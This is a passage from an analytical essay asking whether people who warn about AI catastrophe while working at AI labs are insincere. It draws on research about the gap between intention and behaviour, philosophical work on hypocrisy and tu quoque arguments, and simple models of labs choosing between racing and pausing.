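Failing to do something is good evidence of disbelief when a believer could hardly fail to do it. The inequality shows what that requires. The cost c has to be small and the effect e large, and e has to be large in the believer's own eyes, without depending on what other people do. That gives four conditions:

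1. The act is cheap for someone who holds the belief.
2. It helps if the belief is true.
3. The person knows about it, and knows that it would help.
4. It works even if nobody else joins in.

Evidence from health psychology supports the conditions about how burdensome and how useful an action is. Sheeran, Harris and Epton's *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) pooled experiments in which researchers made people more worried about a risk and then measured what they did. Effects are given as d, the difference between the treated and untreated groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Raising people's sense of risk changed their behaviour by a d of 0.23, which rose to 0.45 when researchers also persuaded them that the recommended response worked and that they could carry it out. The effect was also larger when the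 response was made less burdensome. This suggests that people who are worried about a risk but can do nothing useful about it behave much like people who aren't worried.

People also have to know that an act would help. One study that Whitmarsh and colleagues cite found no relation between environmental concern and work travel, but it also found that few people realized how much flying contributes to climate change. Flying doesn't show indifference to a harm that people don't know they are causing. Even people who know what to do can forget to do it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes an experiment in which 8% of healthy young adults forgot to carry out an intention after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided.

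The last condition matters most for dangers that everyone shares. *Taking action on climate change* observes that people may feel powerless and think that acting will do little unless others also act consistently. Suppose a boycott of AI products would halve the danger if enough people joined, but a given person has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it succeeds. For her, e is one in two million, so staying out of the boycott is compatible with any value of p. Sheeran and Webb list the need for other people's co-operation among the things that make an intention harder to carry out.

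The evidence is less consistent on whether people's own sense of difficulty matters. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that only about half of the studies in one review found that intentions predicted behaviour better among people who felt in control of it. Real obstacles seem to be a better guide than perceived ones to whether people will act on their intentions, perhaps because people misjudge how hard things will be.

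Having no children fails the test, since childlessness would be a great sacrifice for someone who wants a family and would not make AI safer. Refraining from lobbying against one's own safeguard meets the test much better. A warner knows what she has called essential, can keep quiet on her own, and usually loses nothing by doing so. The exception is a lobbyist whose employer orders her to oppose the law. She might lose her job by staying silent, and the 10% in the second invented case would then be too low. It would also be too low if the law were so badly drafted that a sincere supporter of testing might oppose it.

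### How often people fail to do what they intend

Many people fail to do things they intend to do, even when those things are easy and useful. An observer needs to know how common such failures are among people whose sincerity nobody doubts before treating one as evidence of what someone who warns about AI risk believes.

The standard evidence is Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), which combined 47 experiments. Each randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared their later behaviour with a control group's. The treatments raised intentions by a d of 0.66, but behaviour by only 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but outdid only about 64% of them in practice. The effect on behaviour is proportionally smaller for exercise.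 McDermott (2016) cites a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, in which treatments that raised the intention to exercise by 0.45 raised exercise itself by only 0.15.

Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time. The gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and don't, rather than people who act without intending to. Newer work gives similar figures. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 46% of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who planned to exercise regularly later reported that they had not. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies of 47,548 people and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising,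 which means that intentions account for about a sixth of the variation in how much people exercise.

Many of these studies rely on what people say they did, which probably makes people look more consistent than they are. Conner and Norman report that intention and a sense of control together explained 26% of the variation in physical activity when people reported their own activity, but 12% when researchers measured it objectively.

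These rates affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose that half of sincere warners who intend to do A fail to do it, as in the research, and that 90% of insincere warners never do it, which is a guess. The ratio is 0.56, and learning that a warner has not done A lowers the probability that she is sincere from 80% to 69%. Even this drop assumes that she intended to do A.

The figures apply only loosely to AI, however, because most of them concern exercise and other health habits, which take effort week after week, while selling some shares takes an afternoon. Jekauc and colleagues also warn against applying group averages to individuals. In research they cite, day-to-day changes within the same person accounted for about half of the variation in intentions to exercise and more than three quarters of the variation in daily activity. A single lapse is therefore poor evidence about anyone, and a pattern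 over several years is much better.

Critics can fairly expect more of people who have long held their view. In seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when intentions were stable and 0.27 when they were not. Someone who has said for ten years that she means to leave her lab has less excuse for still being there than someone who decided last month.

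For the same reason, a promise should count for less than an act. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a study of nearly 8,000 people for claiming to have motivated climate action when it had measured only what participants said they intended to do. Drake Thomas's offer to burn his equity for a better chance of survival is also a stated intention, and should carry less weight than burning it would.

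Ordinary inconsistency mostly explains omissions. People forget, put things off or get distracted, and so fail to make a donation or send a letter of resignation. Research on the intention–behaviour gap does little to explain why someone who warns about AI risk would make an effort to do the opposite of what she recommends, such as lobbying a legislature against rules she says are needed.

### Five dollars now or five hundred later

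One experiment came close to meeting all four conditions. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California who ran the Family Radio network, announced that Judgement Day would come on 21 May 2011, when God would take true believers up to heaven. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered some of his followers choices between $5 immediately and various larger sums, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted date. They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, whose church also awaits the return of Christ but had set no date for it.

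Someone who was sure of Camping's date expected to lose nothing by taking the $5, because the $500 would arrive after she had gone, and she could at least use the $5 in the days that remained. The researchers offered her the choice directly, so she could not have overlooked it, and she did not need anyone else to choose the same way. A person who only claimed to believe would have given up $495 by taking the smaller sum.

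Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, however large the later payment, while the Adventists were generally willing to wait for far smaller sums. Some people will always prefer cash now, or doubt that a stranger will pay them in a month. The Adventists' choices indicate how common such motives are among religious people who do not expect the world to end on a particular day. They therefore help estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that someone without the belief would act the same way. Critics of people who warn of a danger nearly always leave this out.

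A follower's choice between $5 now and $500 later also indicates how confident she was. If q is her confidence that the money will be useless to her by the time it comes, the later payment is worth (1 − q) × $500. She should prefer the $5 only if that is less than $5, so q has to be above 99%. At 95% confidence, the later payment would still be worth $25, so she should wait. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere, and that they did not change with the amount offered. The followers were wrong, and their sincerity had no bearing on that.

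The study was limited to a few dozen people who were willing to stop and talk to economists about the end of the world. Nobody could assign people at random to believe Camping, so his followers may have differed from the Adventists in other ways, such as how much they trusted researchers.

A deeper difficulty is that the followers' choices may still have reflected their values as well as their beliefs. Taking the $500 would have meant admitting doubt, to the researcher and to oneself, and a follower might have given up $495 to avoid that. The paper's own theory allows for this. It follows Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and treats faith as something people may want for its benefits. A follower who thought her salvation depended on not wavering would have turned down any sum a university could afford. Her indifference to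 the price fits a confidence above 99%, but it also fits a strong wish not to waver. The experiment makes it very unlikely that the followers were cynics who would abandon the prophecy for a few hundred dollars, but it is less conclusive about how certain they were.

Camping's followers were unusually easy to test because they expected the end on a named day only weeks away. The same offer would reveal nothing about a warner who puts the risk at 10% within a decade. By her estimate, the chance of catastrophe in any four weeks is less than 0.1%, so she should want about half a cent extra to wait for her $5. Both she and someone who thought the idea was nonsense would take the $500. A ten-year delay would hardly improve the test. Ignoring interest, she should then ask for about $5.56 where a non-believer would ask for $5. That amounts to an extra 1% a year, and people differ in their patience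 by much more than that. A warner with a moderate p(doom) reveals more about her beliefs by whether she takes an easy chance to reduce the danger itself.

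## When pointing out inconsistency is a fallacy

A doctor who smokes advises a patient to give up cigarettes because they cause cancer, and the patient replies that the doctor smokes too. The reply may be true and embarrassing, but cigarettes cause cancer whether or not the doctor smokes. Step 5 of the charge resembles the patient's reply. The critic finds that a warner does not believe her own warning, and concludes that the rest of us need not believe it either. Even if the critic has established step 4 beyond doubt, step 5 needs a separate defence.

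Logicians call the patient's reply a tu quoque, Latin for "you too", which means answering a claim by pointing out that the speaker does not live by it. Textbooks usually class it as an ad hominem argument, one aimed at the speaker instead of at her claim. Another form, the circumstantial ad hominem, points to the speaker's situation, for example that the doctor owns shares in a company that makes nicotine patches. People who dismiss talk of extinction because AI companies profit from it are using the circumstantial form. According to the textbooks, both forms are fallacies of relevance, because the facts about the speaker may be true but have no bearing on her claim.

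In an older and more respectable sense, "ad hominem" means arguing from what an opponent already accepts. The logician David Hitchcock defends such arguments in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. He argues that they are mistaken only when someone claims to have proved the conclusion to people other than the opponent. A critic may therefore fairly ask Hubinger to reconcile his estimate of the risk with his job at Anthropic. If he can't, he has to give up at least one of his commitments, but a listener who never shared them learns nothing about AI from this.

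### What inconsistency can show

Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, discusses Canadian officials who urged citizens to spend their winter holiday money at home, then flew to Florida and the Caribbean. Concluding that their advice was therefore wrong would be a blatant fallacy, but few people explicitly argue this way. Govier thought that critics in such cases usually make a subtler argument: the officials do not follow their own principle, so they do not take it seriously, so others need not take their advocacy seriously, and any reason to follow the principle has to come from somewhere else. She thought the premises gave the conclusion some support, though the steps were not certain.

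Govier's best example comes from Calgary, where city aldermen told striking outdoor workers that wages had to stay low to control inflation. After seven weeks the workers settled for a rise of about 8%. A year later the aldermen voted themselves a 48% rise. The workers were furious. As she reads the case, they would no longer accept lectures about inflation from the aldermen, but they weren't denying that it mattered. Step 5 is defensible if it means only that a particular person's warnings are no longer a reason to worry, but critics who go on to say that there is nothing to worry about have made the crude mistake.

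Inconsistency between what a speaker says and does may also oblige her to explain herself. Govier cites the philosophers John Woods and Douglas Walton, who held that such inconsistency can sometimes shift the burden of proof. Marks accepted something like this burden when he gave his reasons for staying at Anthropic.

*Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives three conditions under which a gap between words and conduct counts against a speaker's sincerity. First, the speaker's circumstances must resemble those the advice is about. A father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 and stays up himself is not a hypocrite, because adults need less sleep. Second, the lapse must be regular. A vegetarian who gives in once and eats ribs is weak-willed, but he still means what he says about meat. Third, the words and the conduct must be close in time, because people change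 their minds. An atheist may well have been an altar boy thirty years ago. By these standards, an engineer who joined a lab in 2021, became worried in 2026 and is still serving out her notice has given no sign of insincerity.

Some critics argue that advice is unworkable because its advocate doesn't follow it. If even an advocate with strong motives and plenty of money fails to, perhaps nobody can. Al Gore, for example, campaigned against carbon emissions but travelled by plane. Aikin compares him to a passenger during a train robbery who says that everyone should rush the robber. Together the passengers would overpower the robber, but one who went alone would be shot, so the passenger is not a hypocrite for staying seated. Aikin adds that the failure may even support the speaker's case, a reply he calls "tu quoque judo". If someone as motivated as Gore cannot avoid flying, governments and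 industry must have done very little to provide alternatives. Similarly, a father who tells his son that smoking is addictive, and who cannot quit, is an example of the addiction he is warning about.

This kind of argument is a way to test proposals, so it applies to someone who says that every researcher should resign, but hardly at all to someone who says that the risk is 10%. The judo reply is limited too, because it works only when the speaker's failure comes from the problem she describes. An executive can say that competition prevents his company from slowing down alone, which his critics can check, but competition does not prevent him from supporting a law that would slow every company down.

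A hypocrite can also lose the standing to blame, meaning the right to condemn others for a fault. Someone who cheats on his taxes is badly placed to denounce other tax cheats, although cheating is still wrong. Jeffers and Schaefer note in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* that most philosophical work on hypocrisy has concentrated on this kind of blame. A chief executive who accuses a rival of recklessness while taking the same risks may deserve the reply "you too". But even an arsonist can truthfully say that a building is on fire, because nobody needs standing to report a danger.

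### When the speaker's word is the evidence

Insincerity does matter to the truth of a claim when the listener has little to go on except the speaker's word. The invented numbers used earlier show how much. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. He cannot judge the technical arguments, but he thinks that a sincere warning from an expert is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, a warning that he knew to be sincere would raise his estimate to 13.6%. A warning that he knew to be insincere would tell him nothing and leave him at 5%. If s is his confidence that the expert means what she says, his estimate becomes

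s × 13.6% + (1 − s) × 5%

| What he knows about the warner | Confidence that she is sincere | His estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| She is certainly sincere | 100% | 13.6% |
| Only that she gave the warning | 80% | 11.9% |
| She has children | 77% | 11.6% |
| She lobbied against a safeguard she had called essential | 44% | 8.8% |
| She is certainly insincere | 0% | 5% |

Learning that she has children lowers his estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Learning about the lobbying lowers it by about three points, so a listener who ignored the lobbying would be too trusting. But even proof that she was lying would only return his estimate to 5%, where it was before she spoke.

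Step 5 has a little more force if the critic can show that an expert looked into the danger and privately rejected it. Suppose that 30% of experts would fear a catastrophe if one were coming, and 10% if none were, which gives the same ratio of three. Then 70% would be unworried in the first case and 90% in the second. A listener who learns that this expert is unworried should lower his estimate from 5% to 3.9%. The drop is small because, on these numbers, most experts are unworried either way.

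A liar can also be right by accident. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, LaBossiere (2026) suspects that industry leaders' talk of extinction is a rhetorical move, and lists several ways they could profit from it. But he allows that they may be telling a "true lie", a statement they do not believe that turns out to be true.

A listener who has examined the warner's arguments for himself is relying on her reasons rather than her word, so learning that she is a fraud should not change his estimate. This holds fully only if his examination was thorough. Aikin points out that an insincere or incompetent speaker may well have picked her evidence selectively, and that people new to a field easily mistake bad arguments for good ones. He calls her inconsistency "meta evidence", meaning evidence about the quality of her arguments. A listener who got all his information from her should look for what she left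 out, and after that he can disregard her conduct.

### Listeners who cannot check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares and Yudkowsky work, urges everyone to judge the arguments. It takes this position in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online supplement to their book. Knowing whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger helps a little in deciding how far to trust them, but not much in assessing the danger. MIRI adds that researchers with nothing to sell gave the same warning years before the companies existed.

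The supplement also gives an example where it is hard to know how to apply distrust. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he left that threat out when he listed his concerns to Congress. A listener who concludes that Altman says whatever suits him still has to decide which statement to discount. The listener has less reason to worry if Altman exaggerated in 2015, but more if he was playing the danger down in 2023.

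The best reply to MIRI is that most people cannot do what it asks. Few voters can assess whether training will give an AI system the aims its makers intended, any more than they can assess a vaccine trial. They have to rely on somebody, so they have to ask who is honest. *Who Speaks for Science?* argues that for non-experts the spokesperson's honesty is usually the most immediate concern, because evidence and credentials are worthless if they are bogus. People do seem to weigh character. In a September 2019 survey reported in *An anchor in troubled times*, 67% of respondents agreed that they trusted scientists because scientists are experts, and 55% because they work according to rules and standards.

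This reply shows that a warner's sincerity is relevant, but it does not make any one warner's conduct decisive. *Who Speaks for Science?* itself recommends looking for a consensus among people with the relevant expertise, drawn from a community varied enough for individual biases to balance out. There is no such consensus on AI. The researchers in the survey Alexander cites were divided, with over half putting the risk at 10% or more. Most of them worked outside the AI companies, so a reader who distrusts AI company employees can exclude them and still find many worried experts. He should apply the same scrutiny to experts who say there is no danger, some of whom also have jobs and shares in the industry.

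### Abortion opponents and rich egalitarians

Arguments like the charge appear in two older disputes, where both sides have had time to work on them. The first is about abortion. Critics of abortion opponents say that anyone who really thought embryos were persons would put great effort into preventing miscarriages, or would adopt frozen embryos left over from fertility treatment. Nicholas Colgrove, Bruce Blackshaw and Daniel Rodger call these "inconsistency arguments" in *Prolife hypocrisy*. In each, the critic describes what a consistent opponent of abortion would do, points out that opponents don't do it, and concludes that they are inconsistent. Steps 2 to 4 of the charge have much the same structure.

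Blackshaw, Rodger and Colgrove object that arguments accusing abortion opponents of inconsistency ignore how much those opponents differ from one another, what else they believe, and how many ways there are to act on a belief. The critics are also sometimes wrong about what people do. *Are prolifers hypocritical?* (2020), by the same three writers, cites a finding by the Barna Group, a polling firm, that American Christians are twice as likely to adopt as the general population. All of these objections also apply to concern about AI risk. People who warn about AI disagree about how likely extinction is and whether resigning would help, and someone who keeps her job may give away much of her salary.

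They also claim that an inconsistency argument hardly matters even if it succeeds, because it is a criticism of a group of people and doesn't threaten the belief that abortion is wrong. Abortion opponents who accepted the criticism could become consistent by fighting abortion and embryo loss much harder, which the critic would think made the world worse. Similarly, someone who warns about AI risk and is convinced that her quiet life doesn't match her beliefs may change her life and keep the beliefs.

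William Simkulet argues in *The Moral Significance of Abortion Inconsistency Arguments* (Simkulet, 2021) that the three writers' objections fail and threaten to undermine ethical inquiry. Another critic, Joshua Shaw, accuses them of misrepresenting the arguments they attack. They have published replies to both men, including *Inconsistency arguments still do not matter* (Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger, 2021). Simkulet's worry is reasonable when it comes to moral principles, which people often test by asking whether anyone can accept their consequences. If a principle implies that miscarriage is among the worst disasters in the world, and even its defenders cannot bring themselves to treat miscarriage that way, that is some reason to doubt the principle.

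The claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade is a forecast rather than a moral claim, and it can be true even if nobody can live with its implications. Reluctance to accept those implications may be a reason to reject the bridge premise, which is partly a claim about what people ought to do. The abortion dispute therefore supports inconsistency arguments in ethics more than it supports step 5.

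The second dispute concerns money. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (Cohen, 2000), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen asked how people who believe in equality can keep high incomes and give away very little. The excuses he examined included that private giving makes too little difference, that justice is the state's job, and that giving so much would be an unreasonable psychological burden. Thomas Nagel, a fellow egalitarian, admitted in a review of the book that grew out of this work that he could give away everything he earned above the national average and "it wouldn't kill me" (quoted in *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism*, Paul, 2023). Nagel said that he was not going to do it, and that every excuse he could think of struck him as a rationalization.

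Neither man treated this as a refutation of equality. Cohen was an egalitarian and wanted egalitarians to behave better, much as Soares wants better conduct from Anthropic. Brennan and Freiman, in *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich* (2020), think the case against the rich egalitarian is even stronger than Cohen made it, but they too draw a conclusion about what such a person owes. Pleasants (2023), in *If You’re an Egalitarian … So What?*, asks why philosophers have paid so little attention to Cohen's question about rich egalitarians, and tentatively attributes this neglect to alief, Gendler's term for an automatic response.

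Paul, less charitably, says the gap may be mere weakness but could also be a sign that the professed aims disguise others. One of his examples is the investor George Soros, who campaigned to preserve the American estate tax but, Paul reports, set up a trust to pass his own wealth to his heirs without paying it. Working around a rule one publicly defends is stronger evidence of hidden aims than failing to give to charity, for the same reason that lobbying against one's own safeguard is stronger evidence than having children. Even so, it is evidence about Soros, and economists would need to study the effects of an estate tax to settle whether it does any good.

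Cohen thought one excuse could sometimes be credible. A rich egalitarian might keep his money because it gives him access to influential people, and so lets him do more for equality than he could by giving it away. People who warn about AI while working at a lab often defend themselves in a similar way.

### Why hypocrisy persuades people anyway

A series of experiments about climate researchers shows that audiences judge hypocrisy harshly. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes the first, in which about 3,000 Americans read about a fictional expert giving a talk on saving energy. In some versions, an audience member asks about the expert's own habits, and the answer is embarrassing. Participants minded a wasteful home more than frequent flying, perhaps because they saw flying as part of the job. Buying carbon offsets helped the expert's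 reputation but did not fully repair it.

In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber repeated the test with 3,646 people. The researcher in the story advised his audience to save energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Half the participants read that he had a modest home with efficient appliances. The other half read that he had a large home with high bills and had done nothing about them. On a scale from −1 to +1, his average credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. In the 2016 experiment, the averages were 0.55 and 0.00.

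The scale exaggerates how much doubt the researcher aroused. Two of its six statements were that his behaviour was consistent with his advice and that he had good reasons for his behaviour. A participant who moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement on only those two would lower the score by 0.67, which is more than the difference in scores between the two homes. The effect on support for the policies was much smaller. On a five-point scale, the large home reduced support by about 0.2 points for five of the policies. For renewable energy, the most popular one, the reduction was 0.07 points and could have been due to chance.

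The experiment also measured outcomes other than the one relevant to step 5: the researcher's credibility, support for his policies and participants' intentions to save energy. Attari and colleagues used belief that the climate is changing to help explain those answers, rather than as an outcome. The researcher was giving advice about household energy, so his own energy use at home was relevant to whether the advice was practical. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and nobody checked whether they later used less energy.

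In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, the researcher had once been wasteful but had reformed. His credibility recovered to about the level of someone with a small carbon footprint, even when his only changes at home were efficient light bulbs and a lower heating bill. This suggests that audiences cared more about signs that he meant what he said than about how much carbon he saved. Attari does not think conduct should settle the matter. In *No One's Perfect*, published in Behavioral Scientist, she says she would take a smoker's advice to stop smoking if the argument was sound.

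Other research asks why people dislike hypocrites. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, propose that condemning a wrong signals that one does not commit it, and that people resent hypocrites for sending this signal falsely. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes their five online studies. In the first, 619 people read about cases such as a student cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the cheating, but only if they had no information about how that character behaved. A second study found that condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than simply denying having done it.

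The third study compared hypocrites, who did something wrong after condemning it, with liars, who did it after denying they ever would. Participants judged the hypocrites more harshly, but the difference was small (d = 0.26), and a replication with 338 people did not reliably find it. Both experiments found a clearer difference between the liars and people who did wrong without having said anything about it.

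The fourth study is the most useful for the dispute about AI. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The final study showed that the confession has to be about that same wrong, since admitting an equally serious but unrelated fault did not help.

Jeffers and Schaefer build on this theory to explain why people can condemn hypocrisy without objecting to either the words or the deed. Many of the commentators who attacked Gore for his large house and his flights see nothing wrong with large houses or flights. Someone who happily eats meat may still despise a campaigner for veganism who secretly eats it too. Jeffers and Schaefer argue that this habit is useful because it discourages false signals. If a vegan organization is hiring, a meat-eater is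 less likely to pose as a vegan when exposure would bring disgrace, so the organization can put more trust in what applicants say. But people who follow this norm would condemn an insincere warning whether the danger was real or imaginary, so their condemnation doesn't show whether the warning was true.

If the theory is right, people should be fairly tolerant of Hubinger and Marks, who never concealed where they work, and harder on an executive who supports safety in public and resists it in private. But candour does not always help. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, which reports six studies with 3,545 participants, found that people who said lying was sometimes all right, and acted accordingly, could be judged more harshly than hypocrites who said it never was. Similarly, a researcher who says that the risk is 10% and that her reasons for staying are mixed may lose more goodwill than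 if she condemned the whole industry and quietly kept her job.

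## Working for an AI company while warning about AI

The strongest form of the charge is that people who warn about AI while working at frontier labs are building the thing they fear. Resignation is the most serious of the critics' demands because making AI models more capable may bring a catastrophe closer, which saving for a pension does not.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI labs with bridge builders. Structural engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. The lower figure is 10,000 times what a bridge engineer would accept, and the risk falls on everyone, including people who never chose to take it.

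Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He was answering a post by Scott Alexander, who opposes a view he named SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). On this view, worried companies must stop whether or not their rivals do, and worried employees should quit whatever their role. Both men take the risk of extinction seriously and would welcome a global pause, but they disagree about the bridge premise that a believer would quit. If well-informed believers disagree about this premise, critics can't treat it as obvious, and staying at a lab does not show that someone doesn't believe in the risk.

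### Four reasons for staying

The simplest defence is that someone else would take the job. The supplement gives the example of a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who sees the danger but reasons that OpenAI would carry on without her, and that Google would carry on without OpenAI. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, explained his own AI company in a similar way, saying that AI was coming whether he took part or not and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Even if this is true, it shows only that taking the job does no extra harm, and it gives the researcher no reason to take it beyond the salary.

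A more ambitious defence is that a careful lab should lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that the company set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down why, and those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

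Decker (2026) argues for leading on different grounds in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He says that monitoring and delay cost money, and only a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) The argument depends on the size of the lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it most needs the time.

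Safety researchers also say that they need access to frontier models to study them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) supports this claim. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment on the weak models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. However, a researcher can have access to a model without working for the company that is building the next one, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. If researchers still have so much to learn from current models, they also have a reason to study them for longer before anyone trains their successors, which is close to what Amodei proposes.

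The remaining defence is that success would bring enormous benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Unlike the others, this defence justifies some risk by the reward, so the size of both matters. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive now, the delay would still be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 10% or more, the benefits are therefore a good reason to build AI eventually, but a poor reason to hurry.

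### What a replacement would do

A job's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the worker takes it and what would happen if they didn't. In the worker's own view, the job is justified if it removes more risk than it adds, counting only the added risk beyond what a replacement would add. The table shows this calculation for two employees of the same lab, using invented numbers. Each unit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

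| | Risk removed | Risk added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 10 | 2 |
| Her likely replacement | 6 | 2 |
| Researcher who trains more capable models | 1 | 20 |
| His likely replacement | 1 | 17 |

The safety researcher removes 10 units of risk and adds no more than her replacement would, so she passes. She also passes a stricter test that credits her only with the 4 units her replacement would not have removed. The researcher who trains more capable models removes 1 unit and adds 3 more than his replacement would, so he fails both tests.

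A model-builder who is better at his job than the next candidate adds more risk than that candidate would, whereas a better safety researcher removes more. The model-builder could reply that he is no better than the next candidate, but the labs' pay suggests that their staff are hard to replace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions Anthropic advertisements offering around $400,000 for entry-level staff, and pay of eight or nine figures for top engineers at its competitors.

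He can still argue that a careful lab should lead. If his work keeps a careful company ahead, and that lead removes more than 3 units of risk, the job passes after all. But his defence then depends on the whole company's strategy, which he may have little power to influence or check, while the safety researcher can point to her own results.

A lab that loses one engineer can hire the next candidate on its list, but it would struggle to replace several hundred who left together. So an employee may be right that resigning alone would achieve nothing and still have a reason to ask her colleagues whether they would leave with her.

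Comparative advantage, meaning the work in which someone gives up least by not doing something else, is a better guide to which job they should take than what they are best at. Some people who warn about AI defend their jobs on the second ground, saying that they are best at machine learning. Suppose Ann would remove 10 units of risk at a lab or 8 as a government adviser, while Ben would remove 6 at a lab or 1 in government. If Ann takes the lab job and Ben advises, they remove 11 units between them, and if they swap, they remove 14. Ann should therefore go into government, even though she is better at lab work than at advising and better than Ben at both.

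### Building while asking for a rule

Companies face a version of the same problem. Suppose two labs, A and B, care only about avoiding catastrophe, and each believes it is the more careful one. The next table shows each lab's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, again with invented numbers.

| | B builds | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | A: 20%, B: 20% | A: 12%, B: 25% |
| **A stops** | A: 25%, B: 12% | A: 5%, B: 5% |

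While lab B is building, lab A expects a 20% risk if it builds too and a 25% risk if only B does, so A builds. B reasons the same way. But both would prefer to stop together, which would cut the risk to 5%. A lab in this position can train its next model and, without contradicting itself, ask the government for a rule that binds everyone. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander ranking his preferences similarly. His first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

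The defence depends heavily on the 25% figure. If A thought that stopping alone would leave the risk at 18%, it should stop regardless of what B did. One reason to expect a lower figure is that labs respond to each other. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's race to the front leads others to race too, so they might slow down if it stopped.

Even a lab that accepts the 25% figure has a reason to consider stopping first. If q is the chance that B follows when A stops, the risk after stopping is 5% × q + 25% × (1 − q), which is below 20% whenever q is above one quarter. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a less risky experiment, in which a lab stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others do not follow. If a failed attempt would raise the risk only from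 20% to 21%, the experiment is worth trying when the chance that B follows is above about 6%. The difficulty, according to Irving, is that the lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Still, a lab that cites the race without ever testing whether its rivals would slow down is using only the part of the argument that favors continuing.

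Real companies also want profits, which can change the payoffs in the table. If A valued having the market to itself as much as an 8-point cut in the risk, it would keep building even after B stopped, because 12 minus 8 is less than 5. An agreement would then need inspectors and penalties.

### Vance on Frankenstein

In September 2026, US Vice President JD Vance complained on the All-In Podcast that people at the frontier of AI were announcing that they had built Frankenstein and proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the solution. According to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), he said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. He added that Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool, and that companies desperate to defend themselves against it could not get the tools to do so.

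Vance's complaint was about conduct, not Amodei's sincerity, so it does not depend on step 4. Everybody he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest and was not seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour.

Vance's argument is a weak answer to the request for regulation. If Anthropic stopped, its rivals could continue, and only the government can make rules for them. Amodei pointed out in his September essay that some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support, so Vance was telling the labs to solve alone the part of the problem where they most need the government's help. He also exaggerated the proposal. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to admit unilaterally, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and only after that has governments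 attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states.

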